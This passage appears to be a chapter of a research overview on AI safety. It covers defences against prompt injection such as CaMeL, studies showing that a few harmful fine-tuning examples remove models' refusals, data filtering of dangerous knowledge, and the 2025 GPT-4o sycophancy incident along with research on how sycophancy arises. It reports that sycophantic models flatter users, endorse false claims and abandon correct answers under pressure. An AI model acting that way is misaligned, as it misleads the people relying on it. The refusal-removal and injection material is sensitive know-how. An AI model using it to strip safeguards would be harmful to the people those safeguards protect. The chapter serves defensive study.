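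New models don't always resist injections better than old ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes Anthropic for playing down a decline in how well Mythos 5 and its safeguards block injections, and finds similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model does about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

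### Whether a full cure exists

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be completely solved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar conclusion that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The NCSC doubts that developers can fully remove the problem, because a language model only predicts the next token and can't keep commands apart from data as a database can. It advises developers to reduce the risk and limit the damage, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison 2025).

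Models have improved a lot since then, and The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 shows how far opinion has moved. This improvement is consistent with the NCSC's argument, because a model can learn to separate instructions from data very reliably without any built-in barrier. But without that barrier, nobody can guarantee that the next attack will fail. Programmers can often prove that ordinary software will never run a certain input as a command, whereas developers of a language model can only measure how often known attackers succeed.

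### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Developers can get firmer guarantees from the software around the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless to an isolated chatbot and dangerous to an agent that can change a database. If an assistant that reads outside emails can't send anything out, an injected instruction may still spoil its answer but can't leak the user's files. Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting an assistant's permissions, which also helps against backdoors, and keeping outside content apart from internal documents. They accept that the separation makes an assistant less useful, since it may ignore relevant information in a customer's email.

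Anthropic supplements its probes with a classifier that can block risky actions before they happen, so an attack has to get past both. But these checks are also trained systems, and the stronger version of Shade still succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its attempts on Fable 5.1 with the probes on.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay last week's plumbing bill. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the bill, read the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the bill but can't use any tools, so it can only return the two values. A hidden instruction in the bill can't add a step, such as forwarding the user's emails, because the model that writes the program never receives the bill.

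The attacker could still put a false account number in the bill. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against rules before acting. A rule might require the user's approval for any payment to an account number taken from an email.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, with these guarantees, while a system without the defence completed 84 per cent. CaMeL has the most trouble when the right steps depend on a document's contents. If a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the first model can't write the program without reading the list, and whoever wrote the email could have included a harmful task.

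## Refusals that a little fine-tuning removes

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. By late 2023, OpenAI's customers could fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own examples, and anyone could download Meta's Llama 2 and train it further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how this kind of training affects refusals in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*.

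The team collected 330 requests that the two companies' usage policies prohibit, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers graded 5. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 1.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.3 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. After fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with compliant answers, the rates were 88.8 and 50.0 per cent. With 100 examples, they were 91.8 and 80.0 per cent. None of the 330 test requests appeared in the training examples, so the models had generalized from a few examples to many other prohibited requests. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on the ten examples cost less than 20 cents.

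Harmless data also weakened refusals. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. (The starting rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is higher here because the team gave the model different standing instructions.) A company could therefore lose much of a model's safety training while teaching it something unrelated.

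Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 100 refusals to the 100 harmful examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. Adding 250 to the Alpaca data reduced the rate from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, but adding 1,000 did no better.

### What post-training adds

Ten examples can't teach a model much about malware or fraud, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must already have had most of the knowledge in its harmful answers. Fine-tuning changed whether it would use that knowledge.

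This fits a broader view of post-training, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and did so in 65 per cent of cases against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

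Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed a refusal, yet the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten among them that had malicious intent. It is less surprising that ten examples can remove a model's refusals when 13 can teach it to refuse much of the time.

But the hypothesis can be taken too far. A model can win a comparison on tone and layout without being better at hard problems. Olmo 3 Think's gains in competition mathematics during reinforcement learning, for example, are hard to attribute to style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites two critics who similarly argue that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of post-training, so a model can't simply have had the finished ability all along.

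Vergara-Browne's team argued that the dispute persists partly because terms such as "knowledge" are vague, and proposed something measurable instead:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program's length includes any training examples, parameter changes or prompt it contains. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit. The team found that 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image file, were enough to get strong results from a model on some tasks. Getting the best results from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. Pretraining therefore makes good performance possible, but post-training can supply a large amount of the information needed to get it.

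The team measured mathematics, translation and following instructions, but not safety. The hypothesis probably fits refusals better than mathematics, because declining a request takes no new skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes similar findings from research that examined models internally, in which safety fine-tuning often acted as a "wrapper" that suppressed an ability without removing it.

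### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the place in an answer where this suppression happens. They took the 330 prohibited requests, paired each with a harmful answer, and went through the answers one position at a time. At each position, they compared the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of its base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

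KL(A‖B) = sum over all tokens of A(token) × ln [A(token) / B(token)]

A is the probability from the safety-trained model, and B is the probability from the base model. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities diverge.

Suppose only two tokens can begin the answer to a harmful request. The safety-trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 99 per cent and "Sure" 1 per cent, while the base model gives them 10 and 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.99 × ln 9.9 + 0.01 × ln 0.011, or about 2.2 nats. Further into the answer, the choice might be between "the" and "a", with the safety-trained model at 55 and 45 per cent and the base model at 50 and 50. The divergence there is only 0.005 nats.

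In both families of real models, Llama 2 and Gemma, the divergence was likewise much higher over the first few tokens than later. Llama 2 Chat began 96 per cent of its answers to the prohibited requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. People who write that they cannot do something rarely go on to do it, and a model learns this pattern from ordinary text.

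Changing the opening is also an efficient way for safety training to reduce harmful answers. If a base model starts with "Sure" 90 per cent of the time and then gives the harmful answer 80 per cent of the time, it does harm in 72 per cent of cases. Reducing the probability of "Sure" to 1 per cent brings this down to 0.8 per cent, even if the model would still continue from "Sure" as before. Further training rarely corrects how it continues, because people who write example answers don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which by then almost never start badly.

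The same arithmetic helps to explain why a few examples undo the training. If a fine-tuning example begins with "Sure" and the model gives that token a probability of 1 per cent, the loss on it is 4.61 nats. The loss on a later token with a probability of 80 per cent is only 0.22 nats. Large losses tend to produce large updates, so fine-tuning most changes the opening of the response, which determines whether the model refuses. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on 100 harmful examples, six updates raised the harmfulness rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

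### Making refusals deeper

Qi's team tested two remedies. The first was to train Llama 2 Chat on 256 artificial examples in which an answer often began harmfully and then turned into a refusal, along with ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 51.5 per cent of the time and the retrained one 2.9 per cent. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model winning 49.5 per cent of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8 per cent. The retrained model also kept more of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still remove them.

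The second remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the update from each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ = ln(original probability) − ln(current probability)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model. β sets how fast it shrinks. Qi and colleagues set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens of an answer, 0.1 for every later token, and a value in between for the first. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 1 to 10 per cent, the weight is 0.02 when β is 2 and 0.89 when β is 0.1. The opening therefore almost stops changing, while fine-tuning can still change the rest of the answer.

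With this constraint, 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2 Chat's harmfulness rate to only 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent under ordinary fine-tuning. The constraint also helped when the training data was harmless. After training on summaries of conversations, the harmfulness rate was 3.2 per cent instead of 23.4, and the model's summaries were nearly as good. Llama 2 learned less school mathematics under the constraint, scoring 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7, but Gemma scored no lower on the same test. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose this constraint on its customers, but not on someone who has downloaded the parameters.

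Later work has found other ways to extend safety training further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes preference training arranged in stages, which suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into an answer and reading the model's internal signals there. The longer the answer, the more clearly those signals distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. Even a model that continues a harmful answer may therefore contain signals of the harm that safety methods could build on.

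### Competing aims and uneven coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) identifies two causes for safety training failing on some requests and not others, a difference that the position of a refusal within an answer doesn't explain. The first is that training objectives conflict. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and some prompts make it impossible to do all three. The second is that pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form even though none of its safety examples resembled it.

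To check the first cause, the team wrote prompts in which following instructions conflicted with refusing, and GPT-4 gave answers it would normally withhold. When they reversed the instructions that created the conflict and left the requests unchanged, the model gave no prohibited answers. This is good evidence that the conflict mattered, not just the prompt's unusual length or style.

Competing aims could also explain why Alpaca weakened refusals, since its examples train the model only to be helpful. Qi and colleagues suggested this in 2023, but also suggested a simpler explanation, that the model forgets its safety training while learning something else. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical argument for the second explanation, that further fine-tuning does more damage to what a model learned from a small dataset than to what it learned from a large one. Safety data is tiny compared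 with pretraining data, so the model drifts back towards behaving like a base model.

Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to solve either problem. A larger model is still trained on the same competing objectives, and pretraining gives it more abilities that safety training may not cover. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Safety training before post-training

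If a small amount of safety training at the end is easy to undo, developers could start it earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this by adding a mid-training stage of about 200 million tokens to Qwen3 base models. The models trained on both harmful requests and ordinary problems, all in a format that covered the purpose of the request, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences of an answer.

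The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data alone. Afterwards, harmful requests succeeded 7.6 per cent of the time against the 4-billion-parameter model with the extra stage and 13.6 per cent of the time against the version without it. The model with the extra stage also had a higher average score on general abilities, 74.9 compared with 59.4. When the team ran reinforcement learning, leaving out safety examples lowered the final safety score by 1.4 points for the model with the extra stage and by 13.2 points for the one without it.

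The timing seems to matter as well as the data. Harmful requests succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the reasoning examples from the new stage for ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 7.5 per cent when they used them for mid-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found that artificial documents about how AI systems behave influenced a base model more when researchers added them near the end of its training than when they spread them throughout.

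Zhao's team tested ordinary later training, in which nobody was trying to remove the refusals. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports less encouraging results for this general approach. In its experiments, small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override what a model had learned in mid-training. The study used mainly one simple artificial setting and few repeated runs, so it doesn't rule out that a better version of the approach would work.

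Current safeguards do badly against deliberate removal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable parameters, five of which had extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only cases in which the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective method. Fine-tuning is useful because models can learn from a few examples, and anyone who can change a model's parameters can use that same ability to remove its safeguards.

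### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals matters much less if the model lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A list of keywords flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the documents. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then judged which of these to remove, and the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text.

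To avoid working with truly dangerous material, the team used public multiple-choice questions to test related but fairly harmless knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and they resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added in post-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

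However, 300 million tokens is less than 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much computation, and think an attacker would find it harder to get good data. The models were also small, had no instruction training, and answered questions about facts rather than carrying out tasks. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and such prompts together.

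Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on text without toxic passages were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien's team suspects this is because facts must be learned more precisely than behaviour. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, so removing them keeps the model from learning it, but a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text.

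Removing whole documents also discards useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model became slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject, but not at others. After the same training to refuse medical questions, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. Refusal was probably easier for it to learn because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text.

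Filtering alone can look much weaker under another measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical text, then counted how many tokens of medical articles the filtered model needed before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. A model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in O'Brien's experiments, but the two figures measure different things. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical writing, which improves its predictions, long before it learns enough facts to answer specialized questions.

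Glarou and Jaggi made relearning slower by adding one update after every 50 ordinary updates in pretraining, which raised the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, which is 20 times as many as with filtering alone but only about 0.01 per cent of its pretraining text. For a model with 113 million parameters, the factor was only 3, so the method may become more useful with scale, though the settings for the largest model differed slightly. The loss on general text was almost the same as without any filtering, but performance on biology fell more than it did with filtering alone.

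A filtered model can still use information from its prompt, which may be an advantage for a company that keeps its model's parameters private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could store the removed material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users, such as biologists with a legitimate need. The model would remain useful to them, and nobody else could recover the knowledge just by getting past a refusal.

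## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model that ran ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users by Friday. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, some for deeply personal advice.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a first account published that week, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. A sycophantic model changes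 or shades its answer to suit the user, without any new evidence from the user.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), discusses the causes in more detail. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, based on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes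 training runs that test each change separately.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, and the results of its tests of ability and behaviour looked good. A small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it, but this trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

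### Learning from comparisons

Developers use preference training because people can often judge answers they couldn't have written. Most readers can pick the better of two letters of condolence, for example, though no program can check whether such a letter is good. These rankings helped make InstructGPT far more popular with OpenAI's contractors than GPT-3, and preference training also made Olmo 3 Think better at conversation.

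When people do the rating, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the raters' choices between pairs of answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with the same score are each expected to win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another is expected to win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher, 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

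The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. The aim is to maximize

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model‖starting model)

where KL is the same measure of divergence that Qi's team used to compare safety-trained models with base models. A larger β allows the model to move further in pursuit of reward. This problem has an exact solution:

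new probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × e^(β × reward)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when a bias in the ratings grows during training. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement then earns ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points, more than correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2β). The middle column shows how often the trained model agrees with the false statement, and the last column shows what happens if raters choose the correction 55 per cent of the time instead:

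| β | Raters slightly prefer agreement | Raters slightly prefer correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

Training can therefore turn a preference that raters barely show into something the model does nearly every time. But by the same arithmetic, a slight preference for the truth becomes a strong habit of correcting people. The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with the false statement only 1 per cent of the time, training with β = 10 would raise this to 7 per cent.

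The example gives all agreeing answers the same reward. When rewards vary, the side that wins more comparisons may not have the higher average reward, because reward depends on the logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine different corrections 60 per cent of the time, but loses to a tenth, very good one 99 per cent of the time. Its average lead in reward is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.1 points, so the average reward favours correction even though agreement wins most of the comparisons.

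Shapira's team tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

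This is good evidence for the mechanism. It also shows that the reward models scored correction higher on most of the questions, so optimizing against them doesn't have to make a model more sycophantic overall, although it did in the one full training run that the team compared. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, which no developer has.

### What raters reward

The idea that raters cause sycophancy owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

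The team then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers selected answers with the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

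The preference for agreement looks weaker in a newer study that accounts for whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three sets of human preference data. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters were sampled across five countries to capture diverse values. In all three sets, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

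Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. For valid factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So it matters a lot who rates the answers and what they think they are judging. Chatbot Arena's voters, like the people who press thumbs-up in ChatGPT, were rating a service they used themselves. Even from cases where agreement is justified, a reward model could learn the cruder rule that agreeing is good.

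Sycophancy can come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The team had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Placing a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 finished models with no further training. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

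### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training created sycophancy, a model should show little of it before that stage. Two studies from October 2026 tested this on open models with published checkpoints.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is the sequence of versions from a base model to a released one. They used 240 short accounts of people's actions. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to nuts. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, trying both "wrong" and "acceptable" for every account. The user then stated an opinion, questioned the verdict, or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

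They measured two kinds of yielding. Deference is how far the second verdict moves towards whatever the user says. Capitulation is how much more often the model abandons its first verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. On the peanut account, Hermes 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, had a 12 per cent probability of abandoning its first verdict after the neutral remark and a 94 per cent probability after an opposing opinion, a capitulation of 82 percentage points.

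In most lineages, both kinds of yielding were present before post-training, but they began at different times:

- In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion jumped from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, just as instructions and answers entered the data in mid-training.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first published checkpoint.
- Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, which raised its capitulation from 10 to 27 points.

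Between the base model and the released one, capitulation typically changed by about 11 points, upwards in some lineages and downwards in others.

Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for each released model from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that change without any pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training removed 85 per cent of the remaining prediction error. Using a model that someone else had trained from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shares its base with Hermes 3, but on the peanut account the opposing opinion raised its chance of abandoning the verdict only from 49 to 60 per cent. Tests of a related model are therefore not a reliable guide to the questions on which a model yields, even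 if the two have similar average scores.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how it changed the probabilities of the answers:

gap = ln [P(model's own answer) / P(suggested answer)]

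push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives its own answer 60 per cent and the suggested one 20. The gap is 1.1, so a push of 1.5 overcomes it. If the model gives the two answers 95 and 2 per cent, the gap is 3.9, and the same push doesn't change the answer. Post-training widened models' gaps by a factor of two to twenty. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model while giving the user's claim just as much weight. The wider gap also makes its wrong answers harder to correct.

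Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked their sources much as its released descendant did. For instance, a professor's statement generally moved a model more than one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 such comparisons, the same source had more influence on both the base model and its descendant. This is expected, since pretraining already teaches models to use their prompts. But some of the effect is not really deference, because just mentioning an answer as one of the options had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

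The results were different in conversation, when the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the team could test mostly kept their answers, and almost always did when they had been confident. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of confidence. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those in which they were most confident. In Tülu 3, this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in Olmo 2 it grew at every stage.

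### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that base models follow an opinion that names an answer. Huang and Cai also found that most base models abandon an answer in conversation, but Yao's team found that this behavior comes mainly from post-training.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in what the user says. In Huang and Cai's main measure of capitulation, the user gives an opinion that names the other verdict, which is stronger pressure than a bare objection. When Yao's team had the user name an alternative in the second turn, the Llama 3.1 base model also abandoned about half of its answers. But this difference can't explain all of the conflict, because Huang and Cai also tested bare objections, and Olmo 3 began yielding to them during mid-training.

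The number of options probably also matters. If a verdict can only be "wrong" or "acceptable", objecting to one implies the other, whereas objecting to one of four options leaves three possibilities. Yao and colleagues report that their base models resisted objections less well on a set of questions with only two options.

The two studies also differ in whose answer the model had to defend. Yao's team counted only questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. Huang and Cai supplied the first verdict, so a model often had to defend one it would not have chosen. When a user objected, the model may have returned to its own view. The neutral remark only partly corrects for this, because a model under pressure is probably also more likely to abandon a verdict it never held.

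Finally, "base model" covers different kinds of training. Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and answers during mid-training, and its capitulation rose when this data was introduced. If such data teaches models to capitulate, the effect would appear in mid-training for Olmo 3 and in supervised fine-tuning for models first trained on it at that stage. The two studies would then have found the same cause at different stages. This is plausible but unproven, because several things change at once when mid-training begins, and K2-Horizon capitulated from the start. Testing the same checkpoints with both planted answers and answers the models wrote themselves would show how much the method matters.

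A third study supports the view that preference training plays a secondary role. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave three open models three tests of sycophancy at each stage. The first test counts correct answers that a model abandons when a user argues against them. The second counts agreement with the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and AI research, and the third averages several forms of excessive validation in personal advice. The scores are percentages:

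| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoned answers | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoned answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
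| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on opinions and personal advice. Base models abandoned correct answers most often. This seems to contradict Yao's team, but here the users offered arguments and even citations instead of a bare objection. Base models also change their answers without any pressure, so instability may explain some of these reversals.

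Together, the three studies make it very unlikely that preference training is the only source of sycophancy. They provide less evidence about the effect of human ratings. No human raters chose Olmo 3 Think's preference pairs, so its checkpoints can't show what rewarding a thumbs-up would do. The models that wrote most of its fine-tuning examples had themselves been post-trained, and their answers may have passed on habits from preference training. The GPT-4o update remains a credible case of user approval making an existing tendency much worse.

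### What remedies achieve

Training a model to change its answers less often is not enough, because users are often right. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model should keep a high-confidence answer when a user objects without giving a reason, give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and change its answer more readily when its initial confidence was low. None of their 13 checkpoints did all three, but each behavior appeared in some of them, so the goals don't seem to exclude each other.

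Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result as little as possible. In the example with the 55 per cent preference, the penalty is 0.2 points, which cancels the raters' bias and leaves agreement at 30 per cent. The developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement during training, and the penalty does not reduce the starting model's existing sycophancy. The team did not test the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar one made the selected answers less sycophantic.

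Bhattacharjee's team recommends changing the data instead, by using more representative raters and checking that the examples don't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. This would still reward justified agreement, but its effect has not been measured either.

Another approach, consistency training, has the model answer a plain question, then trains it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the user's opinion. In a 2025 experiment with Gemma 2 2B, this training raised a score for avoiding sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62 and hardly affected general knowledge.

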